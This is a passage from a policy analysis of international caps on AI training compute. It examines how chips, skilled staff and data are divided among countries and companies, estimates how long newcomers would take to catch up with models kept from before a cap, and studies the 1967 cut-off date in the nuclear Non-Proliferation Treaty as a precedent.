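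There are three public estimates of how this capacity divides among countries. One is a count of known clusters by location, from the same project as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Another, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is based on who bought the chips. The newest uses customs records to trace where chips ended up, and its results are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

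| What the estimate covers | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips sold, by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Over 70%, counting only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Just over 5% |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | About 10%, including chips made in China |

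The American figures agree, but the Chinese ones differ by a factor of three. The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly gives about 9 percent, close to the customs-based figure. The 15 percent figure is China's share of only the clusters that outsiders had found, so it could be too high or too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) used this cluster data and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little is public. Overall, China appears to have about a tenth of the world's capacity, and perhaps somewhat more.

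That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, play only marginal roles in AI computing. It adds that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent out their clusters over the internet. The fifth-largest AI data centre by power is in Johor, Malaysia, according to Epoch AI, and a company called DayOne runs it. A register by country would count it as Malaysian whoever its customers were.

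Chip owners and chip users are often different companies, even within the United States. At the end of 2025, Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, which was about a quarter of the world's capacity and more than twice China's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little capacity and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the five best-equipped American developers were using. The table shows these estimates alongside the number of large models each developer had built.

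| Developer | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 2 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

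OpenAI alone was therefore using nearly as much capacity as China had, smuggled chips included. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's capacity. Other companies had the rest, for uses such as ranking posts on social networks. Rental arrangements also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty that gave each chip owner an allowance would therefore deal mainly with cloud companies, and AI developers would have only the capacity that their rental contracts gave them.

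The largest single site by computing capacity is xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, followed by one that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, with just over a million, according to Epoch AI. The largest by electrical power is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which can draw 1,037 megawatts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. China's computing capacity may well be spread across a larger number of smaller sites.

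The biggest planned sites are American as well. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft is building one in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of any in operation. Negotiators would have to decide whether unfinished sites like this count as existing stock.

American companies also design most of the chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of total capacity and Google and Amazon for much of the remainder, according to Stanford HAI. But the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for new chips, though not for those it already has, and TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

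Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power, at least on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will probably produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if China can't buy foreign memory chips. Total computing power keeps growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is roughly what all of China held at the end of 2025.

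Chips are the easiest of the four stocks to count and inspect, because they are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media. It then studies each site using satellite images and building permits, and sometimes estimates its power from the visible cooling equipment. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. That is good accuracy for outsiders, and inspectors inside the building could count the chips directly. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, but together they may hold many chips.

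Chips are also easy to move in small lots. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. A leading state that hands over chips has fewer left for itself, whereas it can give away a model's weights and still run the model.

### People

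Scher and colleagues' figure of about 5,000 technical staff covers only the top AI companies. Elsewhere in the paper they say that "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Both figures can be right, since capable people also work at universities and smaller firms. But keeping track of 50,000 people would be much harder than keeping track of 5,000.

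Company headcounts don't narrow this down much. Epoch AI's *AI companies* takes its staff figures from company statements and the press. It counts Google's main AI division, but its OpenAI figure includes support staff whose counterparts at Google would be left out. Sales staff are a growing part of the total. Epoch AI sorted the companies' job advertisements and found that 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles and 28 percent of OpenAI's were in sales and related work.

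Market-research firms also report higher headcounts than journalists do. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the two and could not explain the difference. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers for OpenAI.

The evidence on where these people work is even weaker. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, reproduces a ranking from The Economist based on papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. China and the United States lead the ranking, which goes by where a paper's first author works, so a Chinese scientist in California counts for the United States. It also misses people whose employers no longer let them publish, who are probably the ones a cap on frontier training would affect most. If the ranking is any guide, though, China is much closer to the United States in skilled people than in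 chips.

AI researchers can change employers, and companies compete to hire them. In 2025, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay. A researcher who moves takes her knowledge with her, and her former colleagues still have it. Skill therefore spreads, but only as fast as people can teach and learn.

Governments have also moved skilled people across borders. Scher and colleagues mention Project Overcast, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for paying researchers well to act in a state's interest. Inspectors can check where a researcher works and ask what she is working on, but they cannot list what she knows.

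Headcount may also become a worse measure of what a company can do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own), valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents take over much of the engineering, a small team with many chips could do work that used to need a large one, because models running on those chips would supply part of the skill.

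### Data

Nobody publishes how much data the leading companies hold. For most closed models, even the amount of training text is secret, which is one reason outsiders have to guess how much computation was used to train them.

OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI, which gives some indication of how much user interaction data it can collect. Users' requests show what people want from an AI system and where its answers fail. A newcomer can't buy such records on the open market and would need a popular product to collect its own. Chinese companies also have very large audiences. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue may be a poor guide to use, since some of these firms make their money indirectly through advertising and cloud services.

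Licensed text is probably the smallest of these advantages. A publisher that has sold its archive to one AI company can usually sell it to another, so a follower with enough money can catch up unless the first contract was exclusive. The prices and terms are mostly private.

Records of agents at work may be worth more. When an agent repairs software, its log contains each step it tried and whether the final tests passed, and a developer can use such logs to train its next model on long tasks. The companies whose agents do the most work are best placed to collect them. Demand for such work grew very fast in early 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI. But revenue is a poor guide to how many usable logs a company has, because business customers often forbid developers to train on their material. No public source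 shows how many logs the companies keep or how much the logs improve a model.

Some evidence suggests that a developer can build strong models without these stockpiles. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks and credits them to pruning, removing duplicates and carefully selecting the training data. The institute publishes its training data, so anyone can study the selection. However, these benchmarks are a narrow test and don't measure the long practical jobs for which agent logs would help most.

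A company can copy its data at almost no cost and send it anywhere, as it can with model weights. An inspector could count the files, but the count would be a poor measure of their value to a developer, and the inspector would have to trust the company that none were missing. Even if the leaders were willing to share their data, doing so would be harder than sharing weights because the records contain their customers' private conversations and business secrets.

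## Would a cap close the gap or fix it?

The leaders' advantage in models and chips could outlast a cap by decades or fade within a couple of years. That depends mostly on how high the cap is compared with the best existing model, and on how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to match it.

### Three heights of cap

Suppose the leader's best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about the size of Grok 4, and the follower's best took 5 × 10^25. If governments set the cap at 10^27, the leader could only double its largest run, while the follower could increase its own twentyfold. If both kept up the recent fivefold yearly growth, the leader would reach the cap in five months and the follower in a little under two years. After that, both could use the same amount of compute on a single run. The leader would probably still get more capability from the same compute. It could also train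 as many models at the cap as its chips allowed, since the cap wouldn't limit the number of runs.

A cap set at the size of the leader's best model immediately stops the leader from training larger ones. The follower needs about seventeen months to reach the cap at the same pace, and its new model would probably be better than the leader's old one because its engineers would have newer methods. The leader could respond by training a new model of the same size.

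Under either cap, a follower can catch up in training computation, but only with a lot of money. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost four months on 100,000 H100s, and a company with 10,000 would need more than three years. A high cap therefore leaves the leaders' advantage in chips nearly intact.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP, far below what the best existing models used, would make new training almost equal but put those older models out of newcomers' reach. Ten thousand H100s could finish the largest legal run in 28 hours, and a thousand could do it in under twelve days, so OpenAI's huge supply of chips would give it little advantage over a company in Brazil in training any one new model. But the best existing model, which its owner would keep, took 500 times the legal maximum, and no newcomer could legally repeat that training run, however many chips it bought.

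A cap of 10^24 FLOP would benefit China as well as the United States, because Chinese companies would also keep the models they had already trained above it. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24. The cap would preserve a ranking with American companies at the top, Chinese companies below them, and everyone who had built nothing above the cap at the bottom.

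Outsiders can't always tell whether a cap is above or below the leaders' largest training run. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. But if the largest run of mid-2026 used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as extrapolation suggests, the ceiling is already below the leaders' best. Only the companies know how much compute that run used. Delay can also leave a cap below the leaders' best. If negotiators set a cap equal to the compute used for today's best model and then take two years to agree, while the leaders keep scaling at the same rate, the cap will be 25 times too low for anyone to repeat the leaders' latest run.

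### How long would a newcomer need?

Under a low cap, a newcomer can match the old models only through better methods, and a simple formula gives the time this would take. Call the computation behind the best kept model F and the cap C. Let e be the factor by which better methods raise the yield of each operation in a year (this e is not the mathematical constant 2.718). After T years, a legal run of C operations achieves as much as C × e^T operations did when the leader trained its model. The newcomer draws level when that product equals F, which gives

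T = ln(F/C) / ln(e)

With F at 5 × 10^26 and C at 10^24, F/C is 500. The newcomer needs about 5.7 years to catch up if methods improve threefold a year, 3.5 years if they improve sixfold, and 2.2 years if they improve sixteenfold. If methods don't improve, e is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the newcomer never catches up.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By its central estimate, using 500 times as much training computation with unchanged methods adds about 1.04 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

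### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Across that interval alone, the time in the example above ranges from under four years to more than ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this rate with two others: Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate based on falling prices.

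The sixfold figure is from Ho and colleagues (2025). They first measured how ability rises with computation when methods stay the same, using three families of four Meta LLaMA models each. They then credited better methods with the part of the frontier's rise that extra computation could not explain. The two older families imply gains of four- to fivefold a year and the newest implies twentyfold, but the researchers are more suspicious of the newest. Their full range is 1 to 50, and no newcomer would ever catch up if the true figure were 1.

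Followers may do better than either figure suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates progress at the frontier from catch-up, meaning how quickly developers reach an ability that others have already shown to be possible. For each of several levels of ability, it tracks the least computation any model needed to reach that level between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline is sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels is nearly sixtyfold. Rates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and the author's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

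One reader argued in the comments on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post that the results were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. The reader agreed, though, that threefold was too low for catch-up. The reader and the post's author then forecast how much the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall in a year. The author expected a factor of 20 and the reader about 13, so by then they hardly disagreed.

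Part of the difference between 6 and 16 comes from distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate in 2025, whereas the MIRI post includes them, reasonably, because followers do learn from existing models. The right number for a treaty therefore depends on whether newcomers may train on the leaders' outputs. If the Technical Body in MIRI's draft leaves distillation off its list of approved methods, the lower estimates are the better guide.

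Under a cap, algorithms may improve more slowly than even the lower estimates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of two designs, the transformer, which today's language models use, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest standard, but 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The newer refinements they tested, such as different activation functions, gave much the same small gain at every scale. They attribute 88 percent of the total gain they reconstruct, measured in logarithms, to two changes that become more valuable as runs get larger. Much of the apparent yearly improvement in methods could therefore come from companies using more computation every year, which a cap would stop.

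Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates that this evidence implies gains of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the newcomer in the example would need nearly eight years. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate relies on an uncertain extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The post also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. Its author, who helped to write the threefold estimate, now guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

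This table applies the formula to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The results columns use, in order, Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, its estimate for Grok 4, and the extrapolated size of the largest run of mid-2026.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain (e) | Years to match 6.6 × 10^25 | Years to match 5 × 10^26 | Years to match 2.5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated by Epoch AI | 2.2 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
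| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| No improvement in methods | 1 | never | never | never |

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures the wait from when the leader trained its model, so less of the wait remains if the cap arrives later. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. At sixfold a year, a newcomer could match it under the cap by about the start of 2029, whether the treaty began in 2026 or 2028. But by 2028 the leaders would have much better models than Grok 4, and they would keep them under the cap.

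Computation is also a poor guide to how good the kept model is. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a score of 147.4 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 about six and a half months later, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated computation. The formula gives two and a half years for that difference at sixfold a year, and thirteen months even at sixtyfold. It overestimates the time because Grok 4 was unusually wasteful, if Epoch AI's estimate of its computation is even roughly right. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 150.0 with perhaps an eighth of the computation. F should be the least computation that could have produced the kept model with the best methods of its day, but outsiders rarely know that figure.

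The 5.7 years in the example is probably too long for a newcomer with free access to ideas. Moonshot had that access: it could read other laboratories' papers and study their published models, and it didn't need an inspector to approve its methods. A newcomer under MIRI's draft would have far less freedom.

The formula also ignores the computation used to run a model. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and a developer can partly make up for less training by letting its model reason for longer. This helps a newcomer with plenty of chips, but one with few chips may match an old model on a benchmark and still be unable to offer its own model to millions of customers at a competitive price.

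The most important omission is that governments can change both e and C. Scher and colleagues defend their restrictions on research by arguing that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, until even ordinary home computers were dangerous. They add that progress can jump, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal improvement. If their restrictions worked, e would be close to 1 and the newcomer would wait almost indefinitely.

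A treaty that left research alone but kept lowering the cap would also freeze the gap. Suppose methods improve sixfold in a year and a panel of experts responds by cutting the cap to a sixth of its level. The newcomer's largest legal run would then be as effective as it was a year earlier, while the old model would be unchanged. Al Ramiah and colleagues' expert panel could lower the cap in this way.

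A cap could lock in the gap even if its drafters did not want that. A newcomer that matched an old model would add little danger by itself, since the treaty already lets the old model run. But the methods that made the match possible would be just as useful to anyone who secretly broke the cap, and a violator using 10^26 FLOP could build something far stronger than any model in service. A cap strict enough to be safe for decades therefore has to block the development of such methods, which is the only lawful way for newcomers to catch up.

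### What wears a lead down

Chips wear out, but this would do little to narrow the gap between countries. Suppose every AI chip lasts five years and nobody may replace any. If both countries' chips are evenly spread in age, a country with 72 percent of the world's capacity and one with 10 percent each lose a fifth of their original stock every year, so the ratio between them stays the same until both have nothing. In practice, the country that bought most recently, probably the leader, would keep its chips longest. Ageing would close the gap only if followers could replace their chips and leaders couldn't, and no published proposal includes such a rule.

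MIRI counts on chips ageing to weaken countries outside its coalition. Chips "break down with use and become obsolete with age", so if a country cannot buy new ones, its useful stock should shrink while members replace theirs under monitoring. Ageing would then widen the gap between members and outsiders. But models don't wear out, because a company can copy their weights to new chips for as long as it has chips.

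Followers could gain more from researchers who change jobs than from ageing chips. MIRI warns that so few people can advance the frontier that "even a few" departures could give another country's programme a disproportionate boost. Its plan would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-member states and pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that rival states would have to offer more to hire them. Followers inside the treaty would still gain skills as people moved between companies, but only in work that remained legal.

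Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader with less computation. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, developers trained a small model called DistilBERT to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and needed about 3 percent of the computation. Because the larger model has to exist first, distillation can bring a follower close to the best existing models but not beyond them. That limit hardly matters to a follower under a low cap that aims to match a model the leader has kept.

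Access to a model's outputs matters a great deal, and the owner controls it. A leader can refuse to sell to a rival, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude. It can also distil its own models in private. Epoch AI's author thinks there is some chance that OpenAI built o3 partly from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, some models that look cheap to train owe part of their ability to an expensive predecessor, and a newcomer with the same budget could not reproduce them without one. Under a cap, the only expensive predecessors would be models trained before it.

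Open-weight models do the most to spread what the leaders have, because their owners cannot take them back after release. A newcomer under a cap could start from the best open model published before the cut-off date, rather than from one trained with 10^24 FLOP. It would then trail the leaders by the gap between that model and the best closed one.

### How a lag of a few months becomes permanent

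Several groups measured how far open models trailed closed ones in 2026, and most put the lag at four to seven months. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of around three months in October 2025, so the gap had not narrowed. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, the lag was about seven months, similar to the six to seven months for hacking ability.

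According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on the institute's hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on these tests.

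The measured gap changes with each new model and test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights soon afterwards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still beat GLM-5.2, setting a new high for open models. The article's suggestion that distillation may explain the shortfall is conjecture.

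Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It notes that the private figure could be too high, because testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may serve them in a degraded form. If the post is right, a lag of four months on public benchmarks could be nearer eight.

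All of these numbers describe a race in which both sides are improving. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) distinguishes a lag in time from a gap in level. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in time and nine points behind in level.

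While training is unrestricted, the lag in time matters most. A company that is four months behind will have today's best abilities in four months, so a customer who can wait loses little. Under a freeze on all new training, the company can't reach that level, because doing so takes further work, including larger training runs that the freeze forbids. It stays 8 points behind. After two years, its lag has grown from four months to 28, and it keeps growing by a month every month.

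This is why Bellamy understates his case when he complains that his institute would remain six months behind. It would be six months behind on the day of the freeze and further behind every day after. For the same reason, a customer who doesn't mind an open model's lag today might pay a good deal for the closed model during a freeze, since there would be no better open model to wait for.

How long the follower takes to catch up depends on what the cap still allows. If the cap is above both companies' models, the follower keeps training and closes the gap in about the time it would have taken anyway. If the follower may repeat runs of its present size but not larger ones, and research is unrestricted, the figures of Ho and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of the delay. They estimate that the frontier has risen by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods would add about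 0.3 a year with computation held fixed. A follower four months behind a leader who stands still would need about seven months to catch up. Under a cap of 10^24, the best Chinese developers could not repeat their last runs and, like everyone else, would have to rely on small rounds of post-training.

A cap might also remove one reason the lag has been short. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders because new open models kept coming out, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. A cap would end the supply of larger open models. Anyone could still use the ones already published, so every newcomer would start from at least their level, but that level would rise only as far as post-training and better methods could take it.

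### What renews a lead

Leaders could also keep advancing. Under MIRI's draft, they could replace their chips and keep improving their old models, perhaps by a lot, through post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP each. Epoch AI lists an estimate that single advances in post-training have usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. It puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about the equivalent of 10 times more computation on some benchmarks.

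Suppose a leader discovers another tenfold improvement and applies it to its kept model. If newcomers can't get the method, their wait lengthens by about 2.1 years when methods otherwise improve threefold a year, by 1.3 years at sixfold and by 0.8 years at sixteenfold. If they can get it and it works equally well on small models, their wait stays the same. But the method may work less well on small models. The same Epoch AI post suggests that reasoning training and learning from human feedback would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became important only at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A method like that would benefit the owners of large old models most, even if everybody could read about it.

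Revenue from old models would pay for much of this. A company that may no longer train a frontier model can put the billions it would have spent on the next one into post-training, data or lower prices. But MIRI's post cites a finding by Gundlach and others that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year at the frontier. If prices kept falling under a cap, the company's existing models would earn less each year. Part of that decline comes from rival developers releasing new models, however, and a low cap would reduce that competition. The advantage from user data is harder to lose, because the owner of the best model will probably keep most of its customers.

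AI research by the old models could matter more than all of this. Amodei says it already does, but neither his account of the 2026 acceleration nor the growing use of coding agents at OpenAI shows how much research the models do. Heavy use of agents shows that researchers find them worth running, and a company that sells AI has an interest in saying AI speeds up its own work. When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, some independent experts' median forecasts for when AI could automate AI research fell between 2028 and 2033.

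An Epoch AI review examines the evidence on how far such a process could go. The outcome depends mainly on how much more efficient methods become when total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of AI research produces more than the last and progress accelerates. Otherwise the process fizzles out. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Several assume that methods have improved only threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise them.

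But if most past gains came from scaling up a few ideas, a large supply of tireless AI researchers would not achieve much without larger training runs. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Under a cap, nobody could lawfully run the large-scale tests needed to find out which ideas hold up. The author concludes that a runaway acceleration is less likely than he previously thought, but he gives about a 15 percent chance that methods would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI does the research. Better training data might get around the shortage of computation, and models already in service can help produce it.

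A cap would therefore slow this kind of research without stopping it, and the leaders would do the most of it because they have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. Suppose a leader's methods improve sixfold a year with the help of its old models, a newcomer's improve threefold, and both can train only up to the cap. After two years, the leader's new models would be worth four times as much computation as the newcomer's, and after four years, sixteen times. By then the newcomer may be close to matching the model the leader had when the treaty began, but it would be further than ever behind the leader's new ones.

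MIRI's draft would ban most research into training methods, whether people or machines do it. Inspectors would have to work out whether a data centre full of running models was being used to serve customers or to develop training methods, and both look like inference from the outside. If inspectors could tell them apart, the ban would keep leaders from widening the gap and newcomers from closing it. If they could not, the companies with the most old models and chips would benefit most.

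## What did the 1967 cut-off date in the nuclear treaty do?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known agreement that lets early holders keep something it forbids to everyone else. It has given five countries a privileged status for more than half a century because they tested nuclear weapons before 1967. This makes it an obvious precedent for anyone who suspects that limits on AI would favour the leaders. But the NPT left the five free to go on building weapons, whereas a cap that binds the leaders would restrict what they may newly build. The NPT also used a cut-off date that had already passed, which MIRI's draft treaty does not.

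### The definition

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Article IX(3), which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this definition.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Article II forbids all other members to make or acquire them. International inspections are compulsory only for the members without nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the division into two classes has no end date.

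### From a blank space to a date

Diplomats negotiated the treaty mainly in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen nations that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. Shaker (1980), a member of Egypt's delegation at the talks, traces the definition of a nuclear state from draft to draft in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The first American draft, of August 1965, defined a nuclear state as one with "independent power to use nuclear weapons" as of a certain date, but left the date blank. A revision in March 1966 changed the test to "controlling nuclear weapons" and still left the date blank. So the United States wanted a cut-off from the start but put off choosing the date.

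The Soviet draft of September 1965 had no cut-off date and divided countries by whether they possessed nuclear weapons. The British delegate objected that a country could delay ratifying the treaty until it had built its own bomb. He also pointed out that a country might count as possessing weapons that it was only holding for an ally.

On 24 August 1967 the two chairmen submitted identical drafts containing the definition and the date, neither of which changed afterwards. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, explains in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the chairmen were responding to a worry raised in the talks. The worry was that, without a date, a country that built weapons long after the treaty began might have qualified as a nuclear state.

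The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, sent to American embassies the same day, gives the purpose as preventing any increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. It justifies the choice of 1 January 1967 by citing a UN General Assembly resolution from late 1966, which urged all countries not to do anything that might spread nuclear weapons while the negotiations continued. Governments therefore had notice before the cut-off, although the resolution didn't mention a cut-off date or bind anyone.

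The negotiators also had to decide what a country must have done by the date. Shaker cites an April 1967 proposal to use a government's decision to make or acquire a bomb as the criterion, rather than a test. That might have been a better guide to a country's intentions, but outsiders can seldom establish when a government made a secret decision. The test criterion also had a weakness, because a country that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could in theory have announced it later and claimed nuclear-weapon status.

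### Who qualified

China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. It called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign, although it qualified as one of the privileged nuclear-weapon states. France, which had tested in 1960, also stayed out. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a French embassy complaint that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest of the non-nuclear nations". Both countries joined in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states. Joining late did not affect their status, because the definition depends on when a country tested, not when it joined.

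India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, more than seven years after the cut-off, so it did not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. It described the explosion as peaceful, but that made no difference, because the treaty's definition covers any nuclear explosive device exploded before 1967.

Israel is a closer case. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates Israel's secret ability to build a bomb to around 1967. But Israel had not carried out a known test, so it would not have qualified even if it had finished a bomb in 1966. South Africa later built six devices but never exploded one, and it dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

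A country that first tests after the cut-off can join the treaty only in the class that may not have nuclear weapons. The deputy head of the American arms control agency, Adrian Fisher, confirmed this reading to Congress. Shaker finds that such a country would have to stop making weapons or get the treaty amended. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state that has joined, so any one of the five can keep new countries out of the nuclear-weapon class.

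Any cut-off between October 1964 and May 1974 would have produced the same five names, since no country carried out a first known test in that period. Because the date is fixed, the treaty still has only five nuclear-weapon states, although nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

Countries that the treaty does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states have sometimes gained some of the benefits of that status. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate nuclear export controls, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, although India had never joined the treaty. India's legal status under the treaty did not change.

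### India's objection

Even before the cut-off date was published, Indian diplomats were arguing against dividing states into two classes. In October 1966, according to Shaker, India's representative rejected what he called "non-proliferation in science and technology". In June 1967, the Indian delegate told the Geneva committee that Switzerland, a highly developed country, made no cars but would not sign away the right to make them. He said India would much rather import nuclear devices for engineering work, but that this had to be its own decision.

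Indian leaders were blunter in private. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) summarises American cables, one of which reports a meeting in December 1967 between Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, and Canada's envoy. He warned her that Canada's parliament might demand a review of Canadian aid to India if she refused to sign. Gandhi replied that, with China "at her back" and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping the option of making nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary said the country would never give up "an iota" of its independence by signing.

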